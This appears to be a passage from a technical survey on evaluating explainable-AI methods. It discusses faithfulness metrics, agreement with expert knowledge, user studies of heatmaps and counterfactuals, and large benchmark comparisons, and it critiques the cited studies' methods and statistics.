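4. It selects the part of the experts' graph that contains the same elements and styles, and counts the differences. A lower count is better.

Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues print the SHAP values for one façade, on which the network detected a rounded arch and, with little confidence, a trefoil arch. Applying the steps gives these links:

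| Element | Detected | Link from the explanation | Experts' links |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rounded arch | Yes | Baroque | Renaissance, Baroque |
| Trefoil arch | Yes | Renaissance | Gothic |
| Horseshoe arch | No | Hispanic-Muslim | Hispanic-Muslim |
| Pointed arch | No | Gothic | Gothic |
| Ogee arch | No | Gothic | Gothic |
| Broken pediment | No | Baroque | Baroque |

Making the two graphs identical takes three edits: removing the link from the trefoil arch to Renaissance, adding one from the trefoil arch to Gothic, and adding one from the rounded arch to Renaissance. But Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues write that their procedure basically counts the wrong links in the explanation, and this explanation has only one. Anyone who reuses the metric has to decide whether to count missing links. Neither way of counting considers the size of the SHAP values, so the wrong link, which comes from a value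 of 0.04, would have counted the same at 0.4.

Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues tried four versions of X-NeSyL's training penalty. The penalty grew either linearly or exponentially with the error, and it applied either to each detected element separately or to the whole image.

| Training | Accuracy | SHAP GED |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 86.8% | 0.93 |
| Linear, by element | 86.3% | 0.69 |
| Exponential, by element | 88.6% | 1.16 |
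| Linear, by image | 87.2% | 0.55 |
| Exponential, by image | 88.6% | 1.09 |

Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues emphasise the improvement from 0.93 to 0.55, but both exponential penalties made the agreement worse, and those two versions were the most accurate. They attribute this to the metric, which counts every wrong link equally, while an exponential penalty concentrates on the worst errors. They also acknowledge that training and estimating SHAP values involve chance, and with one figure per version it is hard to tell how much of the difference is noise.

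Another of their results raises doubts about the graph as a standard. They built a classifier that follows the graph exactly, adding up the detected elements typical of each style and choosing the style with the highest total. Its accuracy was only 54.79%. This may be partly because rounded arches, lintelled doorways and portholes, which make up 43% of all the elements in the dataset, are typical of both Renaissance and Baroque. A network that reaches 87% with the same kind of input must be using something the graph leaves out, such as how much each element should count. A faithful explanation of that network could well contain links that the experts didn't draw.

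### Explaining predicted facts

Some models predict facts missing from a knowledge graph, a task called knowledge graph completion. Given "insulin treats ?", such a model ranks the possible answers by a learned score. The explanation is usually a set of facts from the graph that led the model to its answer.

Researchers can create a reference for such explanations by generating facts from known rules. For example, a program can use the rule that a parent's parent is a grandparent to combine "Ana is a parent of Ben" and "Ben is a parent of Carla" into "Ana is a grandparent of Carla". The program leaves this new fact out of the training data, and the model has to predict it. The correct explanation consists of the two parent facts. An explanation that names one of them and Carla's birthplace has a precision of 0.5, because one of the two facts it names is correct, and a recall of 0.5, because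 it leaves out the other parent fact.

The model may not have used the rule, just as an image model may not use a planted pattern. If the graph also contains "Carla is a granddaughter of Ana", the model may rely on that fact alone, and a faithful explanation would then score 0. When a fact follows from several rules, the reference explanations also have to include each derivation.

Real knowledge graphs do not come with correct explanations, and *KGExplainer* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes this as an obstacle to evaluating explanations quantitatively. Its method explains a prediction with a connected group of facts. To find the group, it removes nearby entities one at a time, retrains the model on that part of the graph, and keeps the entities whose removal changes the prediction's score most. For the prediction that Alibaba competes with JD.com, a single path through the graph shows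 that both companies invest in retail. A connected group can add that both are in China, which Ma and colleagues consider a more complete explanation.

Ma and colleagues evaluate the explanations in two ways. The first is a fidelity test, which measures whether the explanation alone is enough to recover the prediction. The original model can't be used for this test because it has already learned from the entire graph, so they train a second network to imitate it using only the facts around each prediction. They then give the second network just the explanation and check how well the predicted answer keeps its rank. This resembles sufficiency, but strictly speaking it shows what is sufficient for the second network rather than the original model. The other evaluation relies on people, and Ma and colleagues report an "optimal ratio" of 83.3% for it.

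The human ratings can't replace the fidelity test. The survey *Comprehensible Artificial Intelligence on Knowledge Graphs* (Schramm, Wehner and Schmid, 2024) treats faithfulness as the measure of quality for post-hoc explanations and notes that post-hoc methods don't guarantee it. It also excludes methods that justify a prediction by reasoning unconnected with how the model made it.

Lonardi, Badreddine and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Post-hoc Explanations of Knowledge Graph Completions*, argue that inconsistent definitions and evaluations make studies in this field hard to compare. They propose to define every explanation as a set of facts X that serves two aims at once:

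minimise |X| and maximise Ψ(X)

|X| is the number of facts and Ψ is their effect on the prediction. For a necessary explanation, the program removes the facts from the training data, retrains the model and measures how many places the predicted answer falls in the ranking. Suppose removing one fact moves the answer from 1st to 16th place, an effect of 15, while removing a certain pair of facts moves it to 31st, an effect of 30. Neither explanation is better, since one is shorter and the other more effective. But a different pair with an effect of 12 would lose to the single fact on both counts.

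Explanation length matters because the existing algorithms have different limits. CRIAGE always returns one fact and Kelpie returns up to four, so comparing only the effects of their explanations can favour Kelpie because it returns more facts.

A sufficient explanation is harder to test, since a model can't learn much from a few facts. Some researchers attach the facts to a different entity and check whether the model's score for the same answer rises. Lonardi and colleagues point out that the algorithms don't account for what the facts mean. A set of facts can strongly affect the ranking without answering any question a user would ask.

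### Agreement without faithfulness

Saporta and colleagues could not tell whether the networks or the explanation methods caused the low scores on chest X-rays, the same ambiguity as with the heatmap of the bird. In their "nightmare scenario," users reject a sound network because its heatmap is wrong. Saporta and colleagues conclude that nobody should rely on saliency maps to check whether a network uses the right part of an image.

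High agreement with expert knowledge can be just as misleading. Wienholt and colleagues imagine a dataset in which every X-ray of a fracture carries the letter R and every other X-ray the letter L, and a network that relies only on these letters. One explanation method correctly highlights the letter, while another highlights random pieces of bone. If fractures take up 5% of the bone, the random method has a hit rate of about 0.05 and the faithful one a hit rate of 0. Wienholt and colleagues cite a similar real case from Zech and colleagues, whose pneumonia network sometimes relied on such letters.

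A sound network may also have good reason to use different parts of an image than experts do. For an enlarged heart, radiologists had a hit rate of 0.972 and Grad-CAM only 0.376. Wienholt and colleagues point out that radiologists mark the whole heart, while a network may need only the heart's edges to estimate its size.

Agreement with experts is still the right thing to measure for some purposes. If a hospital wants software to show where a lesion is, it needs an accurate location, regardless of how the network reached its diagnosis.

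A knowledge-driven method has a further advantage when researchers score it against the knowledge they used to build it. X-NeSyL's training penalty and its metric use the same graph, so comparing it with a method that had no access to the graph would be unfair. A program that ignored the network and always returned the experts' links would get a perfect distance of 0. The improvement to 0.55 shows that the penalty worked as intended. But Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues computed the SHAP values the same way with and without the penalty, so only the network changed, and the result doesn't show that the explanations became more faithful.

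Scores for added background information are even further removed from the model. In *Enriching Artificial Intelligence Explanations with Knowledge Fragments*, Rožanec, Trajkova and colleagues (2022) explained a car-industry manufacturer's demand forecasts and added news stories and entries from Google's knowledge graph. They measured how many of the additions were related to the features in the forecasting model. For the Google entries, average precision was 0.76 for the first entry and 0.46 for the first three. In one case, their software matched the Purchasing Managers' Index, an economic indicator, to the concept of a manager in Gaelic games. A relevance score can reveal an error like this, but not whether the forecast depended on the index.

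Researchers could address the circularity by holding back some of the knowledge during training. For example, they could apply X-NeSyL's penalty to ten of the architectural elements and measure agreement on the other four. Comparing the explanations with a graph drawn up independently by other experts would be a stricter test. Either approach would remove the direct advantage, though the score would still measure agreement with experts.

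An explanation's agreement with expert knowledge is evidence that it is faithful to the model if the model has been shown to follow the experts' rules. For example, the classifier that Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues built from the graph scores each style by adding up its typical elements, so the graph correctly explains the score. Wrong links in an explanation of this classifier would point to a fault in the explanation method or in the conversion to a graph. With a trained network, researchers have to test whether it follows the rules, for instance by editing the chest tube out of an X-ray and checking whether the diagnosis changes.

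Researchers can also report a faithfulness score beside the agreement score. This would expose the method that highlights random bones, because altering those bones wouldn't affect the network's output. In practice, the two scores may conflict, leaving it unclear which is right. *Saliency-driven explainable deep learning in medical imaging* (2024) reports a type of insertion curve for chest X-rays. Guided integrated gradients scored best, with an area under the curve of 0.735, compared with 0.683 for a random mask and 0.594 for Grad-CAM. Yet the researchers judged Grad-CAM's heatmaps more focused and easier to interpret, and they advise caution with the metric.

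The heatmaps may instead have looked right but left out what the network used. But the random mask's score gives some support to the researchers' view, since a random mask contains no information about the network and still did better than Grad-CAM. The experiment with random removals from bird photographs showed that scattered pixels can preserve more of an image than a solid block of the same area, which would put Grad-CAM's compact heatmaps at a disadvantage. Without the random mask, Grad-CAM's low score would have looked like clear evidence that it was unfaithful.

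## Studies of whether computed scores predict usefulness to people

To learn whether an explanation helps people, researchers have to give it to them and measure what they do with it. Grad-CAM's low score on chest X-rays and the researchers' good impression of its heatmaps don't show whether the heatmaps would help a doctor. A few research teams have tested explanations on people and also computed scores for the same explanations.

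### Four tasks for participants

In forward simulation, participants learn from a model's explanations and then predict its output for other inputs. A model is simulatable to the extent that people can do this. The researcher checks each prediction against the model's actual output, so a participant can succeed even when the model is wrong.

The question participants are asked can determine which explanation works better, just as the choice of perturbations determined which scored better on infidelity. One question could be whether the lender would still approve the applicant who scores 0.9 if the applicant lost their job. A participant who subtracts the Shapley value of employment gets 0.65 and wrongly predicts approval, while one who subtracts the occlusion value correctly predicts rejection. If the question is instead what the applicant would score after losing both income and job, only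 the participant with the Shapley values answers correctly.

An explanation can also reveal the decision that people are asked to predict. If a method printed only the lender's decision, such as "approved", people could predict it perfectly without learning how the lender decides. Some researchers therefore show participants explanations during training and hide them during the test.

In error detection, participants see the model's output and judge whether it is right. This is close to what a loan officer does, but the result depends heavily on what participants already know about the subject. In assisted decisions, participants do the task themselves with the model's help. This tests practical value most directly, though an explanation may raise accuracy just by persuading people to accept the advice of a model that is usually right. In the last design, participants rate explanations. Ratings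 are easy to collect for any type of explanation, but they record opinions, and people can be satisfied with an explanation that taught them nothing.

The first three designs need a comparison group without explanations, because participants might have done equally well on their own. In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) criticise an earlier experiment that showed people the same cases first without explanations and then with them, because practice alone could have improved the second result. In their own study, they assigned each participant to only one condition. They gave one group heatmaps that did not depend on the model, to test whether any heatmap helps by making people look more carefully.

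### Heatmaps and human accuracy

Biessmann and Refiano (2021), in *Quality Metrics for Transparent Machine Learning With and Without Humans*, compared three ways of ranking the pixels in photographs of happy and angry faces: plain gradients, layer-wise relevance propagation and guided backpropagation. Sixty-two participants named the emotion in images that showed only the top 5% to 60% of pixels, and the network classified the same images. People did best with guided backpropagation and worst with plain gradients. No method was clearly best for the network, and plain gradients sometimes came first.

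The paper's full title ends with "Are Not Correlated", but Biessmann and Refiano compare rankings and report no correlation coefficient. Their task measures how recognisable the visible pixels are, not whether people understand the network. Guided backpropagation tends to trace edges, and edges make a face easy to read. The same method failed the weight randomisation test, so its success with people is poor evidence that it explains the network.

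Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) tested how well 320 lay participants could detect an image classification network's errors in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*. Each participant saw a photograph, the network's label and its confidence, and decided whether the label was right. Some also saw a heatmap from Grad-CAM or from Extremal Perturbation, which searches for the pixels that best support the label. Others saw a heatmap of the most eye-catching object, computed without the network, or the three most similar training images with the same label.

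On a mixture of ordinary photographs and photographs altered to fool the network, participants were right 72.4% of the time when they saw only the network's confidence, 72.6% with Grad-CAM, and 76.1% with the similar images. On ordinary photographs alone, heatmaps raised accuracy from 84.8% to as much as 88.8%, but the heatmap computed without the network helped too, so the gain can't all come from explaining the network. On the harder task of identifying dog breeds, Extremal Perturbation lowered accuracy on the mixed set from 61.7% to 56.7%.

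Nguyen and colleagues then compared participants' accuracy on each image with three scores for its heatmap: the pointing game, the intersection over union, and whether that overlap exceeded 0.5. The correlations were between 0.15 and 0.22 for Grad-CAM on everyday objects and between −0.12 and 0.07 in all other cases. These scores measure overlap with a box that a person drew around the object, so the result is evidence against using plausibility as a proxy for usefulness and doesn't concern faithfulness. The comparison covers only images that the network labelled correctly, which leaves out the errors that participants were supposed to catch. As few as two people saw some combinations of image and explanation, which makes the accuracy figures noisy and pulls any correlation towards zero.

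Colin and colleagues did test a faithfulness metric. They collected data from 1,150 people and used forward simulation with hidden explanations. Participants studied five examples, predicted the network's output for seven new images, and repeated this twice. The measure of usefulness is

usefulness = accuracy after training with explanations / accuracy after training without them

In the final round of one task, for example, people trained with Grad-CAM were right 84.1% of the time and those trained without explanations 62.9%, a ratio of 1.34. The table combines the three rounds.

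| Heatmap | Husky or wolf | Two families of leaves | Kit fox or red fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| Plain gradients | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Gradient × input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Heatmap that ignores the network | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

The husky network relied on the background, such as snow. Grad-CAM, occlusion and SmoothGrad significantly helped people discover this. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients helped with the leaves. No method helped with the foxes, where the network misclassified half of the images shown.

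Colin and colleagues plotted usefulness against the deletion score and found a weak relationship that was, if anything, negative. They conclude that focusing on faithfulness seems to reduce usefulness. Their evidence for this is limited, because they tested only six methods on three tasks, and no method helped on one of the tasks. The result may also reflect a flaw in the deletion score, since its rankings change with the replacement value.

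They found a stronger relationship with how similar the two classes look in the highlighted regions. Even a perfectly faithful heatmap shows only which parts of an image the network uses, not which features of those parts. If it highlights the ears of both foxes, the viewer still doesn't know whether the network responds to their shape, size or colour.

### Setting the correctness in advance

Explanation methods differ in appearance and complexity as well as in faithfulness, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of faithfulness. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, isolated it by constructing their own heatmap explanations. They generated randomly wandering curves of 200 points and added to each a peak (class A) or valley (class B) 30 points wide at a random position. A simulated AI classified each curve by this feature. The random parts had peaks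 and valleys of similar size, so participants needed the heatmap to know which one the AI had used.

For one group, the heatmap covered the feature exactly. For three other groups, the researchers shifted it sideways so that only 85%, 70% or 55% of the highlighted area lay on the feature. The 200 participants practised on 20 curves with feedback and then predicted the AI's class for 20 more. The heatmap was visible during the test, but its position was unrelated to the class, so it couldn't reveal the AI's answer. Guessing would give 50% accuracy.

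| Correctness of the heatmap | Mean accuracy | Participants who could name the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Accuracy was significantly lower at 70% and 55% than at 100%. The difference between 100% and 85% was inconclusive, with a 95% confidence interval from a loss of 14.8 points to a gain of 1.7.

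Baer and colleagues interpret the small difference in accuracy between the 70% and 55% levels as a sign of a threshold, below which further errors do no harm. But accuracy at the 70% level was already within five points of guessing, so it had little room to fall. Accuracy fell by 6.6 and 8.1 points over the first two steps down, which fits a steady decline towards chance just as well. Testing more levels between 70% and 100%, or using an easier task, would help distinguish the two interpretations.

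Many participants stayed near chance even with a fully correct heatmap. Of the 51 people who had one, 23 got at least 16 of the 20 test curves right, and only 12 of those 23 could say what the AI was looking for. The other 11 may have learned a rule they couldn't put into words, or predicted well from a wrong idea of what the AI was looking for. So forward simulation doesn't fully measure understanding either.

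The experiment has no group without heatmaps, so it can't show whether a poor heatmap is worse than none. The errors are also all sideways shifts, while real methods may scatter importance over the whole input.

### What ratings measure

Participants' opinions were only loosely related to their performance. In Baer and colleagues' experiment, 59% of participants who saw fully correct heatmaps agreed that they understood how the AI worked. That fell to 40% when the heatmaps were 70% correct and 37% when they were 55% correct, although participants' predictions in those groups were little better than guesses. Ratings correlated with participants' accuracy (0.28 to 0.43) when the heatmaps were fully correct, but in most other cases they barely correlated.

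*Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) also reports mixed results. People who were more satisfied with the practice phase tended to make fewer errors in the test (a correlation of −0.39), but satisfaction with the AI agent was almost unrelated to error (−0.07). Participants were about equally satisfied with the agent whether its explanations were actionable or placebic (looking like reasons but carrying no useful information).

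Computed scores don't predict ratings well either. Liedeker, Ell and colleagues (2026), in *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?*, had 167 people rate 85 counterfactuals about mushrooms, obesity and heart disease for accuracy, understandability, plausibility, detail and satisfaction. They compared the average rating with seven metrics, including the number of features changed and the distance from the original case. Across all 85 counterfactuals, only the trust score, which compares a counterfactual's distance from other classes with its distance from its own, had a significant correlation with the average rating, at 0.31. The correlations for the other six metrics were below 0.1 in size.

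In the mushroom dataset, several metrics correlated negatively with the ratings, down to −0.64. In the obesity dataset, most correlations were positive, up to 0.52, and in the heart disease dataset none was significant. Liedeker and colleagues infer that people preferred small changes for mushrooms and fuller explanations for obesity. However, their scale ran from 1 for "definitely yes" to 4 for "definitely no", and they don't mention reversing it. If they didn't, people's preferences were the opposite of what they infer, though the correlations are just as strong.

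Liedeker and colleagues also tried all 127 combinations of the seven metrics as predictors of the ratings. Most did worse than guessing the average rating, and adding metrics beyond three or four made the predictions worse. But with only 25 to 30 counterfactuals per dataset, the study could reliably detect only correlations of about 0.5 or more. They reply that a metric with a correlation below 0.3 would be of little practical use, but they could still have missed correlations between 0.3 and about 0.5.

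### How often researchers test with people

Such studies are rare, although the 0.7% that Suh and colleagues reported is probably too low. They worked with a librarian to search Scopus, a database of research papers, for work on explainable or interpretable AI. They then used a second search to narrow the results to 253 papers whose title or abstract had a word such as "human" or "user" shortly before one such as "experiment", "test", "evaluation" or "interview". Three people assessed each paper, set aside 16 as off topic, and found a study with people in 128 of the rest.

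Suh and colleagues' count is better read as a minimum. Their search terms did not include the word "study", so an abstract that mentioned only a "user study" would not have matched. The search also left out workshop papers and anything not in English. Suh and colleagues argue that even a tenfold error would raise the share only to 7%, but they also cite Nauta and colleagues' figure of 22%, which is about thirty times their own.

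Many of the 128 papers reviewed tested students, although the intended users were doctors, pilots or security experts. Some just asked participants whether an explanation was explainable, and 13 didn't report how many people took part.

### Whether faithfulness should be measured without people

Suh and colleagues compare an explanation to a signal, which can't be called successful until someone confirms that the receiver understood it. Biessmann and Refiano likewise hold that interpretability can't be defined without reference to a human observer. Colin and colleagues suggest that faithfulness metrics may no longer be suited to advancing the field. On this view, a metric unrelated to human performance is of little use.

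Dembinsky and colleagues agree that studies with people are the best test of whether explanations help people, but want faithfulness measured separately. They argue that people can't resolve the ambiguity of the bird heatmap because they can't see the model's reasoning. *AttributionLab* (2023) blames confirmation bias for misplaced trust in a heatmap that looks right, but still considers human judgement useful for finding faults.

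This objection is strong against ratings and weaker against forward simulation, in which participants only have to predict what the model will do. But people can predict most of a model's decisions even if they misunderstand how it makes them. If a lender looked at income, and good income and home ownership nearly always went together, someone who thought the lender looked at home ownership would be wrong only about applicants for whom the two differ.

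A weak correlation between a metric and human performance doesn't settle the dispute, because the metric may measure faithfulness badly, or something else may have held participants back, such as a heatmap's inability to show what the network saw. Baer and colleagues avoided the first problem by setting the heatmaps' correctness themselves. Nobody with a heatmap at 70% or 55% correctness got more than 75% of the test curves right, while many people with a fully correct one did no better than chance. In that task, faithfulness was necessary for good predictions but didn't guarantee them. A lender could reasonably use a sound faithfulness metric to reject bad explanations, but would need to test the rest with loan officers to find out whether they help.

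### Scores trained on human ratings

Some researchers try to avoid repeating user studies by training a program to predict people's ratings. In *Benchmarking XAI Explanations with Human-Aligned Evaluations*, Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues (2024) built a score called PASTA this way. They collected about 633,000 ratings from 24 trained annotators, covering 20 explanation methods and 1,000 images. The annotators answered six questions, including whether the explanation matched how they would explain the label, whether it could be trusted, whether it was easy to understand, and how much it changed when the image changed.

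To score a heatmap, the program lays it over the photograph and converts the result into a list of numbers with a vision-language model, a network trained on images together with text. For an explanation made of concepts, it converts a sentence containing the concepts instead. A smaller network then estimates the rating for each question from these numbers and the predicted label. Heatmaps and concepts therefore receive scores on the same scale, which deletion curves can't provide. Kazmierczak and colleagues tested the program on images and explanation methods that weren't used in training.

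The objection to this kind of score is that an explanation can score well by being persuasive. The program receives the picture, the explanation and the label, but no information about how the model reached that label. Two networks that answer "dog" will get the same score for the same heatmap, even if one relied on the grass. A developer could raise the score by highlighting the dog in every photograph of a dog, and this would work better the more accurately the program imitates the annotators.

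The risk is practical because Kazmierczak and colleagues propose using the score to design explanation methods that people find easier to interpret. They also propose plotting it against a faithfulness metric, which could reveal a method that always highlights the dog, if the metric isn't biased towards compact heatmaps. Another option is to train the score on how accurately people predict the model's output after seeing an explanation. Those data would cost far more to collect than ratings, but a heatmap that misled people about the model would then tend to score lower.

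## Large comparisons of explanation methods

For the approved loan applicant, Shapley values do better on five of the nine faithfulness scores and occlusion does better on four. Without the deletion and insertion areas, occlusion would lead four to three. The choice of metrics can also change which method leads on real models, so some researchers test many methods on many metrics instead of picking a few.

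### Seven saliency methods on photographs

*Quantitative Evaluations on Saliency Methods* (Li, Bai and colleagues, 2020) compares seven methods on two photo collections, COCO and PASCAL VOC, with two networks, ResNet50 and VGG16. (Li also led the survey that divided explanation methods into data-driven and knowledge-aware families.) Two of the seven methods have not yet been described in this report. RISE covers random parts of an image many times and averages the masks, giving more weight to those that leave the network's score high. Contrastive excitation backpropagation traces the signal for one class back through the network and subtracts the signal for the others.

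The table shows their results, averaged over the two collections and the two networks.

| Method | Highlighted area on the object (higher is better) | Hit rate (higher) | Maximum sensitivity (lower) | Similarity between classes (lower) | Insertion area (higher) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RISE | 0.217 | 0.750 | 0.002 | −0.239 | 0.434 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.577 | 0.754 | 0.013 | 0.013 | 0.430 |
| Contrastive excitation backpropagation | 0.582 | 0.709 | 0.021 | 0.226 | 0.397 |
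| Guided backpropagation | 0.470 | 0.551 | 0.041 | 0.990 | 0.384 |
| Occlusion | 0.389 | 0.512 | 0.014 | −0.099 | 0.308 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.458 | 0.557 | 0.116 | 0.516 | 0.286 |
| Plain gradients | 0.435 | 0.536 | 0.168 | 0.461 | 0.282 |

Similarity between classes is the correlation between a method's maps for the network's most likely and least likely labels. Guided backpropagation scores 0.990, so its maps for the two labels are almost the same.

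No method is best on every score, although Grad-CAM and RISE do well on most. The first two columns both measure whether a map highlights the object, yet RISE comes last in one and second in the other. Its highest point usually lies on the object, but its maps also contain noise scattered over the background.

Li and colleagues also extended BAM, the benchmark of objects pasted into scenes, to 53 kinds of object and 100 kinds of scene. They tested only the five methods that work by backpropagation, because the others were too slow for 378,830 test images. Grad-CAM again had the highest model contrast score. But Grad-CAM tends to assign high values in general, so they added a second score, based on the object's share of the map's total importance. Grad-CAM came last on this score with ResNet50 and second with VGG16. Its map is a grid of 7 × 7 cells for ResNet50 and 14 × 14 for VGG16, so more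 of the importance spills over the object's edges with ResNet50.

They also searched for photographs on which the scores disagreed. The network labelled these photographs confidently and correctly, and Grad-CAM's map had a high insertion score, but the map's highest point lay outside the object. In some of these, the network had recognised a person by the horse or motorbike nearby. The same network also reported a person in pictures that contained only a motorbike, which supports this interpretation without relying on the heatmap.

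In *Benchmarking and survey of explanation methods for black box models*, Bodria, Giannotti and colleagues (2023) covered more forms of explanation, including rules, typical examples and counterfactuals, for tables and text as well as images. They benchmarked some of the methods for faithfulness, stability, robustness and running time. They measured a surrogate's faithfulness by its agreement with the original model and an attribution's by deletion and insertion, so the scores for a rule and a heatmap aren't on a common scale. They also favoured methods with working code and many citations, so newer and less popular methods were less likely to be included.

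### Seventeen methods and twenty metrics

The most detailed of these comparisons is LATEC, by Klein, Lüth and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI*. It covers images, volumes (three-dimensional medical scans) and point clouds (lists of points on an object's surface). For each kind of data, they used three datasets and three networks, two convolutional and one a transformer. They tested 14 attribution methods and, on the transformers, three attention-based methods. They scored the explanations with 20 metrics, of which 11 measure faithfulness, six measure robustness (stability under small changes) and three measure complexity (how widely an explanation spreads its importance). This makes 7,560 combinations, each scored on 50 inputs.

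Earlier benchmarks often averaged normalised scores into one number. Klein and colleagues give as an example M4, a 2023 benchmark of the faithfulness of feature attributions. They object that an average over a few metrics can depend on one unusual score, and that it hides disagreement. They also note that M4 mostly uses metrics that work in similar ways, which makes agreement more likely. Their own procedure has four steps:

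1. For each metric, dataset and network, they take a method's median score over the 50 inputs.
2. They average these medians over the datasets and networks for one kind of data.
3. They rank the methods separately for each metric.
4. For each method, they compute the mean of its ranks and their standard deviation:

mean rank = (1/M) × Σ rₘ

spread = √[ (1/M) × Σ (rₘ − mean rank)² ]

Here rₘ is the method's rank on metric m and M is the number of metrics. The mean rank measures how well the method does overall, and the spread measures how much its rank varies from metric to metric.

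The table gives the ranks of five methods on images for five of the faithfulness metrics, where 1 is best and 17 is worst. The last two columns use all 11 faithfulness metrics.

| Method | Pixel flipping | Region perturbation | ROAD | Faithfulness correlation | Sufficiency | Mean rank | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLIFT SHAP | 5 | 4 | 9 | 5 | 2 | 4.8 | 3.1 |
| Gradient × input | 7 | 7 | 15 | 3 | 4 | 7.1 | 3.9 |
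| LRP attention | 1 | 1 | 1 | 16 | 17 | 7.5 | 6.0 |
| Occlusion | 16 | 3 | 8 | 2 | 10 | 9.3 | 5.1 |
| LIME | 17 | 16 | 10 | 14 | 9 | 14.7 | 2.9 |

LRP attention, which uses layer-wise relevance propagation to filter a transformer's attention weights, ranks first on three metrics and last or nearly last on two. Its mean rank is close to that of gradient × input, which multiplies each pixel's value by its gradient, but LRP attention's ranks vary much more across metrics. A user who relied on one metric could conclude that LRP attention is the best method or the worst, depending on the metric.

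LRP attention's last place on sufficiency is weak evidence against the method. Sufficiency here is the chance that the network gives the same label to images with similar maps, which differs from DeYoung and colleagues' metric of that name. ImageNet has 1,000 labels, and Klein and colleagues acknowledge that a sample of 50 images will hardly ever contain enough with the same label.

Occlusion, which covers patches of an image, ranks third on region perturbation because that metric also removes patches. It drops to 16th on pixel flipping, which removes individual pixels, because it can't rank the pixels within a patch. Klein and colleagues find that methods rank higher on metrics that work in a similar way, and that similar metrics tend to produce similar rankings. For example, pixel flipping, insertion and deletion mostly agree, so a mean rank that includes all three partly counts the same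 result three times.

Klein and colleagues also tested whether a method's ranks varied significantly less across metrics than random ranks would. For images, this was true in most cases for Kernel SHAP (which estimates Shapley values by fitting a linear formula), DeepLIFT SHAP and Expected Gradients, but in only about 27% of cases for occlusion, gradient × input and two other methods. Agreement between metrics doesn't always mean that a method scored well. For Kernel SHAP, it came mainly from ranks near the bottom for faithfulness.

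Agreement between metrics doesn't prove that they are right. The three complexity metrics almost always agree, but Klein and colleagues distrust them because their rankings don't match how the maps look. All three treat each pixel separately, so a few scattered dots count as simpler than one compact patch. Grad-CAM's maps score as complex, although most viewers would probably find them easier to read than scattered dots.

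### How ranks change with the network and the data

Klein and colleagues also report faithfulness ranks for each kind of network. The number of methods varies, so each heading in the table gives it. Ranks ending in .5 are ties. The study did not apply Grad-CAM to point clouds.

| Method | Images, convolutional (14) | Images, transformer (17) | Volumes, convolutional (14) | Volumes, transformer (17) | Point clouds, convolutional (11) | Point clouds, transformer (14) |
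|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected Gradients | 1 | 1 | 5.5 | 1 | 11 | 7 |
| Integrated gradients | 6 | 6.5 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 6 |
| Guided backpropagation | 8.5 | 5 | 7 | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| Grad-CAM | 3 | 9.5 | 14 | 16.5 | – | – |
| LIME | 14 | 16.5 | 9.5 | 15 | 2.5 | 2 |

Expected Gradients resembles integrated gradients but averages over many baselines taken from the data, so the user doesn't have to choose one. Klein and colleagues say it is consistently among the best methods for faithfulness and robustness and recommend it as a first choice. This holds for images and volumes, but on point clouds it was the least faithful of the 11 methods for convolutional networks and ranked 10th for robustness. On images, it also ranked last of the 17 methods on every complexity metric.

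They report that rankings usually carry over from one network to another, except for layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) and class activation maps such as Grad-CAM. In robustness on images, LRP tied for first with Grad-CAM and Expected Gradients on convolutional networks but ranked 14th on transformers. They had to use a different propagation rule for the transformers, so the two ranks are for slightly different versions of LRP.

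LIME's results are harder to interpret. Klein and colleagues advise against using it or Kernel SHAP on high-dimensional data, but they gave each method only ten altered copies of an input. They divided images into 16 × 16 pixel patches, so a standard 224 × 224 pixel image has 196 patches, and ten copies are far too few to estimate a coefficient for each. On point clouds, each of the 1,024 points was a separate feature, so ten copies were even less adequate, yet LIME had the best mean rank for faithfulness. Its low rank on images may therefore be due more to the small number of copies than to the method, and its high rank on point clouds raises doubts about what the metrics measure there.

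Klein and colleagues chose the methods' settings by looking at maps for five inputs per dataset. They took the metrics' settings from earlier work, but changed them where the scores barely distinguished between methods. They did this before computing any rankings, so they could not favour a particular method on purpose. However, changing metrics' settings to separate the methods can make them look more different than they are.

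### Comparisons on tabular data

Tables with a few dozen columns take less computation to test than images, so researchers can cover many more datasets. OpenXAI has leaderboards for a neural network and logistic regression on six tabular datasets. In *BEExAI*, Sithakoul, Meftah and Feutry (2024) tested six explanation methods on about 50 datasets with nine metrics. They compared all six methods on neural networks and three of them (LIME and two estimates of Shapley values) on XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees. They repeated everything, including model training, with five random seeds. They replaced removed features with 0.

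To combine the results, Sithakoul and colleagues counted how often each method came first.

| Metric | Most first places, neural networks | Most first places, XGBoost |
|---|---|---|
| Monotonicity | Shapley value sampling 33%, DeepLIFT 32%, LIME 28% | Shapley value sampling, over 70% |
| Infidelity | Plain gradients, 45% | LIME and Shapley value sampling, 38% each |
| Sensitivity | Plain gradients, 52% | Shapley value sampling, 62% |
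| Sparseness | LIME, 73% | LIME, 100% |

Shapley value sampling estimates Shapley values by adding features in random orders. On four other faithfulness metrics, including comprehensiveness and sufficiency, it ranked first at least 59% of the time with neural networks, and no other method ranked first more than 12% of the time.

Counting first places ignores how much the scores differ. On a dataset of diamonds, plain gradients had the best infidelity of the six methods for the neural network, at 0.098. The worst was only 0.107, and the standard deviations across seeds were 0.003 to 0.004, so the top few methods were practically tied. On faithfulness correlation, plain gradients came last with 0.302, far behind Shapley value sampling at 0.884.

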